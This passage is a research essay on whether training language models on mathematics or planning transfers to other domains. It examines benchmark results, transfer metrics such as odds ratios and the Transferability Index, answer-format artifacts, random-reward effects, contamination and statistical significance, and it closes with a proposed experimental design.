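
| Domain | Original | Renamed | Compact | Reinforcement learning |
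|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floortile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Childsnack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Average | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |

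All of these models scored zero on the two unfamiliar domains. Belcamino and colleagues conclude from the first two tests that the model depends heavily on surface details. But most of the loss in each test comes from one domain. Excluding the Maintenance domain, the renamed version averages 79.3%, compared with 81.2% for the original. Belcamino and colleagues trained only one model for each version, and the original model's Blocksworld score fell from 96% to 50%, then rose to 90%, over three passes through the data. A large drop in a single domain could be due to chance variation in training.

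Obfuscation is also a limited test of planning, because a model can cope well with arbitrary names without having any general ability to plan. In the renaming test, the model learned to solve 71.4% of new disguised problems in domains it had practised, but none in a new domain.

### Why imitation can leave gaps

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, explain part of this mathematically. They represent planning as finding a path through a network, where each point is a state and each link is an action. They assume that the model chooses its next step by looking only at its current state and its goal. Let N(g, s, t) be the number of times that training paths with goal g went from state s to state t. A model that imitates these paths perfectly will choose t with probability

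P(t | g, s) = N(g, s, t) / Σₜ′ N(g, s, t′).

Suppose eight training routes to London pass through Paris, six of which continue to Lille and two to Rouen. When the model is in Paris and heading for London, it will choose Lille 75% of the time. If no training route to Madrid passes through Paris, the training doesn't determine what the model should do in Paris when it is heading for Madrid. This is true even if the examples include one route from Paris to Lyon and another from Lyon to Madrid, because imitation training doesn't reward the model for joining them.

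Reinforcement learning can fill some of these gaps, since the model tries routes that weren't in the examples and learns from those that work. Wang and colleagues trained a very small model on a network of 100 points. Reinforcement learning improved its accuracy on start-goal pairs that weren't in training, while further imitation reduced it. But after long training, the model used only one route for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall.

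All of those pairs came from the same network. A new planning domain has a different network, and a model learns nothing about how the new one is connected by exploring the old one. It can then succeed only by working from the written rules, which may be why reinforcement learning didn't help Belcamino and colleagues' model outside its ten domains.

### Knowing the rules and reaching the goal

Planning from rules requires keeping track of how each action changes the situation. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) looked for this kind of internal world model in copies of Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) trained by supervised fine-tuning on either Blocksworld or a simple air-freight problem. The models solved almost every new problem of the same size as those in their training data.

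Emami and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read facts from the models' internal activations partway through a plan. The classifiers could identify legal next actions almost perfectly. In Blocksworld, they could also tell whether the robot arm was empty, but they were poor at telling which block was on top of which. The models had therefore learned only part of the state in a form that a simple classifier could read. Even where the classifiers succeeded, the models may not have used the information to plan.

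The results also depended on the training plans. Some copies were trained on efficient plans. Others were trained on random sequences of legal moves, with the final state of each sequence treated as the goal. A third group was trained on random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. The table gives the Blocksworld results in per cent. All copies were trained on problems with three to five blocks.

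| Training plans | Ranked every legal action above the illegal ones | Reached the goal, six blocks | Made only legal moves, six blocks | Reached the goal, ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Random, no repeated states | 36 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| Efficient | 9 | 59 | 64 | 6 |

The copies trained on random moves best separated legal from illegal actions on problems of the size used in training, but they never reached a goal in problems with six blocks, perhaps partly because their training sequences had only two to five moves. As in the experiment by Belcamino and colleagues, a model could mostly follow the rules without being able to use them to reach a goal.

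Adding one block is about the smallest change that can test transfer, yet it cut the success rate of the best copies from nearly 100% to an average of 59%, with large differences between training runs.

### From one kind of planning to another

Training on more realistic planning has produced some transfer. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3 models on travel planning. The models had to search for flights, hotels and restaurants, then write an itinerary that met all the traveller's constraints. Training on only 180 requests raised the larger model's success rate from 0.6% to as high as 56.9%. GPT-5 scored 21.2% without this training.

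Zhu and colleagues then tested the models on other tasks. These are the scores in per cent before training and after 2,000 steps.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 12.9 → 14.0 | 11.3 → 19.5 |
| Meeting planning | 82.0 → 84.0 | 77.0 → 80.2 |
| Calendar scheduling | 22.7 → 23.2 | 32.2 → 34.4 |
| Following instructions over three turns (third turn) | 75.4 → 77.2 | 77.1 → 78.5 |
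| Customer service using tools | 9.5 → 12.1 | 28.0 → 33.9 |

The biggest gain was in trip planning, the task most similar to the travel planning used in training. All the gains were small compared with the improvement on travel planning itself, and some may come from better tool use or more consistent formatting. Zhu and colleagues credit the strict output format they required. After another 1,000 training steps, the smaller model improved further at customer service but fell below its starting scores in trip planning and calendar scheduling.

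*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer between games that a model sees as images and plays one move at a time. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together, and in Minesweeper, the player finds hidden mines. Sokoban is the box-pushing game from the planning tests. The scores are multiplied by 100 and can be negative.

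| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Eleven of the twelve transfers are positive, but most are small, and the large ones are all to FrozenLake. The untrained model scored almost nothing on FrozenLake, so practice on another game might have helped just by teaching it to make proper moves. The exception is that training on FrozenLake made the model worse at 2048. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned cautious, local moves, whereas 2048 requires organising the whole board.

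Training transferred more between puzzles that the model answers in one go. Training on one category improved 25 of the 30 scores in other categories. Most of the exceptions came from training on geometry, where many tasks need only a single number as the answer. This training made the model slightly worse at algorithmic tasks and puzzles that need several steps.

### Games without instructions

Meng and colleagues also found that a model hardly improved at Sokoban when they left the rules out of its instructions. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, never gives the player any rules. Each game appears as a coloured 64-by-64 grid, and the player must work out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and discovering the goal among the abilities the test requires. Later levels keep the mechanics of earlier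 ones but add new concepts, as *VISTA* (2026) explains, so the player also has to apply what it has just learned to slightly different problems.

The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. If a game has L levels and the model completes the first k, its score is the smaller of

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

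and

Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l × min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L),

where hₗ and aₗ are the numbers of actions that people and the model need on level l. Suppose a game has three levels, and the model completes the first as quickly as people do, needs twice as many actions on the second, and fails the third. The second formula gives (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6, or 25%. The first gives 50%, so the score is 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a model explores wastefully, even if it finishes some levels.

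When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its game benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the program that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for them.

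The choice of harness had already affected the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving reasoning and condensing the history had tripled Sol's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many comparisons put Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both, which gives 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, still a very large improvement. The higher score is also relevant to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, though, because people also remember what they were thinking a few moves ago.

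The low ARC-AGI-3 scores at launch also overstated models' difficulty with planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules, although no leading model had scored above 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. The text versions were not exact copies, since some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but much of the models' difficulty with the originals seems to have come from seeing the grid and reasoning about space.

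Astra's result is strong evidence that a language model can now explore and plan in games it has not seen. It is weaker evidence of far transfer, because 25 of the games are public and a developer could build similar ones to train on.

### Why do the results differ so much?

The planner with 1.7 billion parameters differs from the leading models in several ways, including size, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. In the travel-planning study, the two models reached almost the same peak success rate on the task they were trained on, but the larger one gained more on the other planning tests and on customer service. This suggests size can help with transfer even when it makes little difference to the trained task. But GPT-4.1, which is presumably far larger than the small planner, solved only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' ordinary tasks and none of the disguised ones.

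Breadth of training could matter too. A model trained to plan in only ten domains may learn ten special procedures instead of one general one, for the capacity reasons discussed earlier. Belcamino and colleagues also suggest that ten domains may be too few. Pretraining on a wide range of text is evidently not enough, since GPT-4.1 had that too.

The amount of reasoning is a more promising explanation. The small planner learned to write its plans directly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned at length first. Gemini wrote substantially more on disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A model that can write out a search, check each step against the rules and go back can approach an unfamiliar domain without a ready-made method. Corrêa and colleagues think that training for reasoning probably explains the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. On ARC-AGI-3, however, keeping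 a record mattered more than thinking longer. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

The leading models may also have been trained on planning problems, and their developers don't have to disclose this. Planning problems are well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because the competition domains are public, programs can generate unlimited tasks, and the validator VAL can check the answers. Developers could easily disguise the training tasks too, and the renaming test shows that a model can learn to solve disguised problems in familiar domains and still fail in new ones.

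Such practice could explain much of the planning results. It is a less plausible explanation for Gemini's success at the text games without rules, unless the model had also practised discovering rules. To separate practice from transfer, researchers would need to train a large model to reason at length about ten known domains, then test it on an eleventh they had just invented.

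## How can broad transfer be told from narrow transfer?

Suppose a model succeeds at a task only if it makes a sound plan and knows the relevant facts. If the two are independent, its chance of success is the chance of a sound plan multiplied by the chance of knowing the facts. Suppose also that training in mathematics raises the chance of a sound plan from 0.6 to 0.9 in every subject but teaches the model no new facts. The table uses invented figures to show the effect in two subjects.

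| | Chance of knowing the facts | Success before | Success after | Change in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.9 | 54% | 81% | +27 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Tax law | 0.1 | 6% | 9% | +3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The training helped a great deal with programming and hardly at all with tax law when measured in percentage points, which looks like narrow transfer. But it helped both equally when measured as a ratio. The ratio gives the better picture here because the model's planning improved equally in both.

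But equal ratios don't prove that planning improved. Suppose instead that the model always planned well, but the scoring program could read the format of only 60% of its answers before training and 90% after. Every number in the table would be the same. To tell broad transfer from narrow, researchers therefore need both a suitable measure and a way to rule out other explanations for the gain.

### Points and odds

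Most studies report the change in percentage points. To combine several tests, Hu and colleagues used a weighted average,

Δ = Σ NₜRₜ(A′ₜ − Aₜ) / Σ NₜRₜ,

where Nₜ is the number of questions in test t, Rₜ is the number of times they ran it, and Aₜ and A′ₜ are the model's accuracy before and after training. Running a test more often gives it more weight. They ran AIME 2024 sixteen times and MATH-500 once, so the 30 questions of the first counted almost as much as the 500 questions of the second.

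Hu and colleagues also reported an odds ratio. The odds of success are A / (1 − A), so a model that succeeds 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. The odds ratio is the odds after training divided by the odds before. For a group of tests, they calculated a common odds ratio,

θ = Σ NₜRₜA′ₜ(1 − Aₜ) / Σ NₜRₜAₜ(1 − A′ₜ),

which is above 1 if the model improved. For the two invented subjects, with equally long tests, it is 2.9, which is a poor description of either.

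Odds ratios account for how little a model can gain when its score is already near 100%. A rise from 50% to 73% multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as does a rise from 73% to 88%. If success depended on a single ability through an S-shaped logistic curve, a fixed increase in that ability would multiply the odds by the same factor on every test, however hard the test was. Epoch AI's index assumes such a curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that this assumption determines how large each step in ability appears, and that other curves can fit the scores just as well.

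In the invented example, the logistic assumption is wrong because success requires two things at once, so one improvement in planning produces two different odds ratios. Odds ratios can also become very large when the starting score is close to zero. For example, the Absolute Zero model that went from 0.5% to 76.8% on simple programming tasks has an odds ratio of about 660.

### Recomputing the Transferability Index

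Huan and colleagues, who compared SFT with RLVR on the same mathematics problems, used relative gains. For each test, they divided the change in score by the base model's score, then averaged the results within each group of tests. Their Transferability Index is

TI = 100 × (average relative gain in the target group) / (average relative gain in mathematics).

An index of 100 means that the target scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores. If the mathematics score in the invented example had also risen by half, programming and tax law would both have an index of 100. The index therefore shows a general gain that readers would miss if they compared only the gains in points.

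Its weakness is that a single low starting score can dominate the average. The RLVR model's score on the planning test ACPBench rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, compared with gains of 37%, 35% and 7% on the other three reasoning tests. The table compares the "other reasoning" values printed in the October 2025 version of Huan and colleagues' study with values recalculated from that version's scores.

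| Model | Printed index | Recalculated | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 79.6 | 84 | 15 |
| SFT on solutions with long reasoning | 68.6 | 86 | −1 |
| SFT on solutions without long reasoning | 741.5 | 741.5 | −25 |

On the recalculated index, the first SFT model scores slightly higher than the RLVR model, although RLVR produced the larger average gain in points. Without ACPBench, RLVR leads again, but with an index of only 15. The index for tasks that need little reasoning is just as sensitive to a single benchmark. For RLVR it is 29.3, as printed, but it falls to about 5 without CoQA. The base model scored 10.0% on CoQA, which tests answering questions about a passage.

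The SFT model's index of 741.5 overstates how well it transferred. The index divides by the gain in mathematics, which averaged only 18% for this model, compared with 176% for the RLVR model. Apart from ACPBench, the SFT model's average relative change in other reasoning was slightly negative. The index would be even more misleading if training lowered scores in both groups, because dividing one loss by another gives a positive number.

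The low starting scores may partly reflect answers that the scoring program could not read, since 10.7% is well below what guessing should achieve on multiple-choice questions like those from ACPBench. Huan and colleagues scored ACPBench and CoQA with a standard public program, using one response per question. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same base model on ACPBench. Substituting that score lowers the RLVR model's index to about 14, close to its value when ACPBench is excluded. This correction is rough because the two groups may have used different settings.

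Cheng and colleagues found a similarly low CoQA score of 11.8%, so the earlier low score was not an accident of a single run. But a model that can answer 42.6% of graduate science questions should be able to answer more than about a tenth of questions about a passage it is given. The model may have written long replies where the test expected a few words, but someone would have to read the responses to find out.

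### Adding up the gains

Meng and colleagues, who trained models on visual puzzles and games, measured each source domain by its transfer breadth,

B = Σ max(0, Δₜ),

where Δₜ is the change in points on target t. The formula adds up the gains and counts every loss as zero. Geometry has a breadth of 17.1, but its gains and losses together come to 12.3.

The sum also includes the domain each model was trained on. "Cognition", a category that includes mentally rotating objects and completing patterns, has the greatest breadth at 33.1, and algorithmic puzzles come second at 28.7. Leaving out the training domain drops cognition to 16.4, fifth out of six, and puts algorithmic puzzles first at 27.8.

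This correction is unfair in a different way, because cognition scores were the easiest to raise and only the model trained on cognition gets no credit for raising them. A fair comparison of two source domains has to use the same targets for both. On the four categories that neither model was trained on, the cognition-trained model is ahead again, by 14.2 to 12.3.

Counting losses as zero also turns random error into apparent transfer. Suppose training has no effect on five targets, but each measured change has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Only the positive errors will count, so breadth will average about 5 × 0.4 × 3, or 6 points.

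### How many examples does the training save?

All of these measures compare test scores right after training, so they would miss the faster learning of a second task that Thorndike and Woodworth thought possible. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured this kind of benefit in language models at OpenAI.

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" compared models trained only on Python code with models trained on ordinary text and then Python. It calculated the "effective data transferred", which is how much more Python a model without the earlier text would have needed to predict code equally well. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, this was roughly a thousand times the amount of Python the model saw.

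When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted their results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python in the later training, N is the number of parameters, and k, α and β are constants. For transfer from text to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. The benefit relative to the actual data, D_T / D_F, therefore shrinks as the data grows. With ten times as much Python, it is only about 15% as large.

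Hernandez and colleagues propose α as a measure of how close one kind of data is to another, with smaller values meaning closer. When half of the earlier training data was code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096. The value of α for transfer from text to Python can differ from the value for transfer from Python to text, whereas the step profiles and gradient angles that other researchers have used to compare subjects are the same in both directions.

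Transfer measured this way can also be negative. When trained on large amounts of Python, the smallest models did worse if they had learned from text first. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to leave the model less able to adapt.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) measured only one target, Python, and only how well models predicted the next token. According to the paper, it isn't clear whether the results would extend to reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) covered several target data sets, but measured prediction error directly instead of calculating effective data.

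The idea is still useful for reasoning. In the invented example, the improved planner scores only 9% in tax law because it rarely knows the facts. To reach 54%, it would have to know them 60% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model. If legal examples teach those facts, the improved planner needs fewer examples to reach that score. A test taken before the models studied tax law would show the improved planner only three points ahead.

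This method requires researchers to retrain each model on several different amounts of target data. The result also depends on the score they choose as the goal, because the earlier training might reduce the number of examples needed to reach 50% by thousands but not reduce the number needed to reach 90%.

### Answers in the wrong place

A scoring program usually has to find the final answer in a model's response before it can grade the answer. Many programs look for a box, which mathematicians use a typesetting command to draw around a result. Training on mathematics often teaches models to box their answers.

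*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When asked for a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B correctly stated in a sentence that the answer was B. A copy trained on mathematics with RLVR gave the same answer but put the B in a box. A program that reads only boxed answers marks the first answer wrong and the second right.

Lyu scored the same stored responses twice, once with scoring programs copied from public code and once with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. The format gain is the part of the improvement that disappears under the second program. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain was 30.6 points with a program that read only boxes and 9.8 points with Lyu's program, so the format gain was 20.8 points, or 68% of the total.

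The main result covers four models with 7 billion parameters and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The trained models gained an average of 22.5 points when scored by the public programs and 4.0 when scored by Lyu's program, so 82% of the apparent gain was format gain. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the figure was 77%, mainly because they found some correct answers from the trained models that Lyu's program had missed.

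The reason is that the trained models boxed their answers more often. Among responses with an answer that Lyu's program could read, 58.3% of the trained models' contained a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'. On two mathematics tests, both groups boxed nearly every answer, so format gain was close to zero. Training could therefore give a model a real gain in mathematics and a gain elsewhere that comes mostly from formatting.

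The choice of scoring program can reverse the result. On the 500 science questions, two public programs showed a gain of 30.6 points, a third showed a gain of 1.0, and a fourth showed a loss of 1.8. The fourth looked for a line beginning "Answer:", which the prompts hadn't asked for. The third found many base-model answers that Lyu's program had missed, so even 9.8 points probably overstates the gain on this test.

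The 82% figure doesn't apply to every published claim of transfer, because nearly all the gain in Lyu's main result came from programs that look for a box first, and Lyu applied them to tests that their developers hadn't used them for. The developers of most of the trained models had used a script based on the more flexible third program. Even with that program, 56% of the gain was format gain in the comparisons where it contributed to the main result.

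The effect also varied between models. For one model with 32 billion parameters, only 2% of the gain was format gain, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Its base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to. Lyu can't tell whether the difference comes from the model's size, its training method or its base model.

Scoring can also make transfer look negative. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all 12 fine-tuned versions of a model seemed to have lost some common sense, with a drop of 3.0 points in the headline result. When the models answered the same 300 questions with only a letter, that drop became a gain of 1.7 points. But no single answer format is neutral for every kind of task, and with letter-only answers the base model did slightly worse than guessing on the logic questions.

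The size of the problem also depends on the test. *R³L* (2026) compared the accuracy of four models under two answer formats before any further training. For two Qwen2.5 models, accuracy on school arithmetic differed by about 7 points between the formats, but most of the other differences were within 2 points.

A format habit doesn't always carry over to other subjects either. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used SFT to teach a small model to box its answers to mathematics problems. It then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set raised it to 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain. Because such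 small changes in the training data have such large effects, researchers can't assume that format effects in one model will be the same in another.

### Gains from random rewards

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards, which contain no information about whether an answer is correct, could greatly improve a model's mathematics score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable reward checks, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. According to Lyu, rewarding the model merely for producing a boxed answer gave a gain of 13.8 points in the same study.

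Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how much one training update can change the probability of a token. In their account, clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as writing its mathematical reasoning as computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds instead that, under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's responses are.

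The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new test that no model could have memorised, only training with correct rewards reliably improved scores.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that contamination did not affect its experiments, because none of its training data sets appear among the sources that Qwen's developers list. But that list may not be complete, and even if the problems used for reinforcement learning were new to the model, it could still have memorised the test.

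The third explanation is that strong models improve under random rewards because they already have the ability. Its supporters argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that some models from other families improve too. The studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models, so *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open.

Some of Qwen's gain may also come from a poor starting point. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the effect in Qwen and found that random rewards did little for a Llama model or harmed it. It also found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions were in the official chat template, the text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. The paper suggests that the usual comparison probably underestimates the base model. If so, almost any training that gets the model used to the test's set-up would look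 like an improvement in mathematics.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems. The results were very different when an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning came before each string than when the model saw only the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper suggests this happens because an instruction can prompt a model to do something useful, and random updates can then make that behaviour more common. It proposes random-reward training as a way to find out what a model can already do.

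Random rewards would be a useful control in studies of transfer. In *When Domains Interact*, training on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points. Researchers could train another copy of the model on the same puzzles with random rewards. Learning to solve the puzzles would explain at most a small part of the original gain if this copy gained 20 points in mathematics, but would be a much better explanation if it gained two.

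A gain that also appears under random rewards isn't evidence that something the model learned about puzzles helped it with equations, though the gain can still be useful to people who use the model.

### What was the model trained on?

Contamination can affect the target test as well as the source. A model might have memorised a law exam during pretraining but rarely finish its answers. If training in mathematics taught it to finish them, its law score would rise because it could now give the memorised answers. Contamination can also hide transfer, since a model that already remembers most of the answers has little room to improve.

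Mixed training data can also make practice in the target subject look like transfer. In Huan and colleagues' comparison of published models, General-Reasoner, which was trained with reinforcement learning, has the highest index of transfer from mathematics to other reasoning, 262.9. But the training data its developers collected also covers subjects such as chemistry and business, and the "other reasoning" tests include graduate-level chemistry. Some of the measured transfer therefore probably comes from practice in the subjects tested.

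At least that collection is public. When Hu and colleagues looked for models to study, they started with 466 candidates on Hugging Face and confirmed that 31 had been through reinforcement learning. Only 12 of these had disclosed their training data and also met the requirements for size and base model. (They then added a few related models to reach 18.)

The leading companies disclose far less, and the question matters most for their models. When a new version of Claude or GPT improves at both mathematics and contract law, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer also bought training environments about contracts. Independent researchers can write new legal questions, which rules out memorised answers, but the developer may still have trained the model on thousands of similar ones. Outsiders therefore can't check Amodei's claim that gains spread to tasks without checkable answers.

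### How large must a difference be?

Even without any of these problems, a small change in score may be luck. If a model's true accuracy is A and a test has n questions, the standard error of its score is

√(A(1 − A) / n).

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error √2 times larger, or 5.0 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a difference has to be about twice its standard error, so two single runs would have to differ by about 10 points. On the 30 questions of an AIME competition, they would have to differ by about 25 points.

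Comparing the two models question by question makes smaller differences detectable, because both face the same easy and hard questions. If exactly one of the models is right on 20% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, the threshold for a statistically significant difference in scores falls to about 6 points. Running the test several times also helps by averaging out random variation in the responses, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

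Huan and colleagues averaged three runs on GPQA-Diamond. By either threshold, their RLVR model's 15.1-point gain over the base model is too large to be sampling error, but its 1.8-point lead over the first SFT model could easily be sampling error.

Sampling error can also make broad transfer look narrow. In the invented example, with 198 questions per subject, the 27-point gain in programming would be clearly significant, but the 3-point gain in tax law would fall short of the 5 points needed for significance at such low scores. A researcher would report a significant gain only in programming, even though planning improved equally in both subjects.

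Detecting small gains takes many test questions. If accuracy is about 50%, a measured difference of 3 points between two independent runs is statistically significant at the 5% level only with around 2,100 or more questions per run. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points requires around 4,400 per run.

In a large transfer matrix, some cells will look significant by chance. A matrix that uses the same six domains as sources and targets has 30 cells that measure transfer between different domains. If none of the transfers were real and the cells were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one cell was significant at the 5% level.

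None of these calculations allow for differences between training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because the random seed, a number that controls chance events in training, affects the order of the problems and the solutions the model tries. Measuring these differences requires further runs with different seeds.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

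In a better experiment, researchers would rank the targets by their distance from the source before training any model. They could use dimensions like those of Barnett and Ceci to rank, for example, new kinds of mathematics, delivery planning, bug fixing and tax law. If they ranked the targets after training, they might call one "near" because scores on it had risen. The α of Hernandez and colleagues wouldn't work for this ranking, because they calculate it from the transfer itself.

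The target tasks should be new and have answers that a program can check. Researchers could invent a small tax code with its own allowances and penalties, so no model could have memorised the answers. Each task should come in two versions, one with the relevant rules in the question and one without. Including the rules removes most of the need for prior knowledge, so better planning can raise the score. In the opening example, supplying all the facts would raise the gain in tax law from 3 points to 30.

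Each base model would then need several copies with different training:

| Training on the same mathematics problems | What a gain on the target tasks would suggest |
|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | Transfer, if the gain is larger than in the rows below |
| Reward for answer format only | The model learned how to present its answers |
| Random rewards | Training brought out something the model could already do |
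| No further training | Changes in the test set-up between runs |

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used a format-only reward in this way. It found that rewarding a model for being confident in its own answers generally worked better than rewarding only the right format. It also notes that the two rewards will give similar results if a test is so easy that the right format is almost enough for full marks, or so hard that no method helps. For the comparison to be informative, the target tasks therefore need to be of medium difficulty for the base model.

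Researchers should store every response and score it with at least two programs, as Lyu recommends. This takes little extra work because nobody has to train or run the models again. They should also report how often each program finds an answer in the base model's responses, since a low rate is an early sign of possible format gain.

The experiment would need at least three base models from different families, because so many surprising results come from Qwen. One should be Olmo 3 or another model with public pretraining data, so that researchers can search the data for similar problems. Three base models, three kinds of further training and five random seeds for each combination would require 45 training runs. That is a lot for a university group, but Hu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter models on a single set of eight processors.

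Finally, researchers would train each copy on increasing numbers of target examples and record how many it needs to reach a preset score. Suppose a base model needs 4,000 examples from the invented tax code to reach 60%, the format-only copy needs 3,800, and the copy rewarded for correct mathematics needs 1,000. Mathematics training then reduces the number of examples needed by 3,000, and learning the format accounts for only about 200 of that reduction.

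If reasoning is a general skill, the copy rewarded for correct answers should beat the others on the versions that supply the rules, even in subjects ranked as distant, and it should need fewer examples there. If the training taught only mathematical techniques, the copy's advantage should disappear beyond the nearest targets. A gradual decline in that advantage with distance would support the intermediate view that subjects share some methods but not others.

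Results from small models may not apply to the largest ones. Only the companies that train the largest models can repeat the experiment at full scale. They would leave one subject with checkable answers out of a training run, then publish how many examples the finished model needs in order to learn it.
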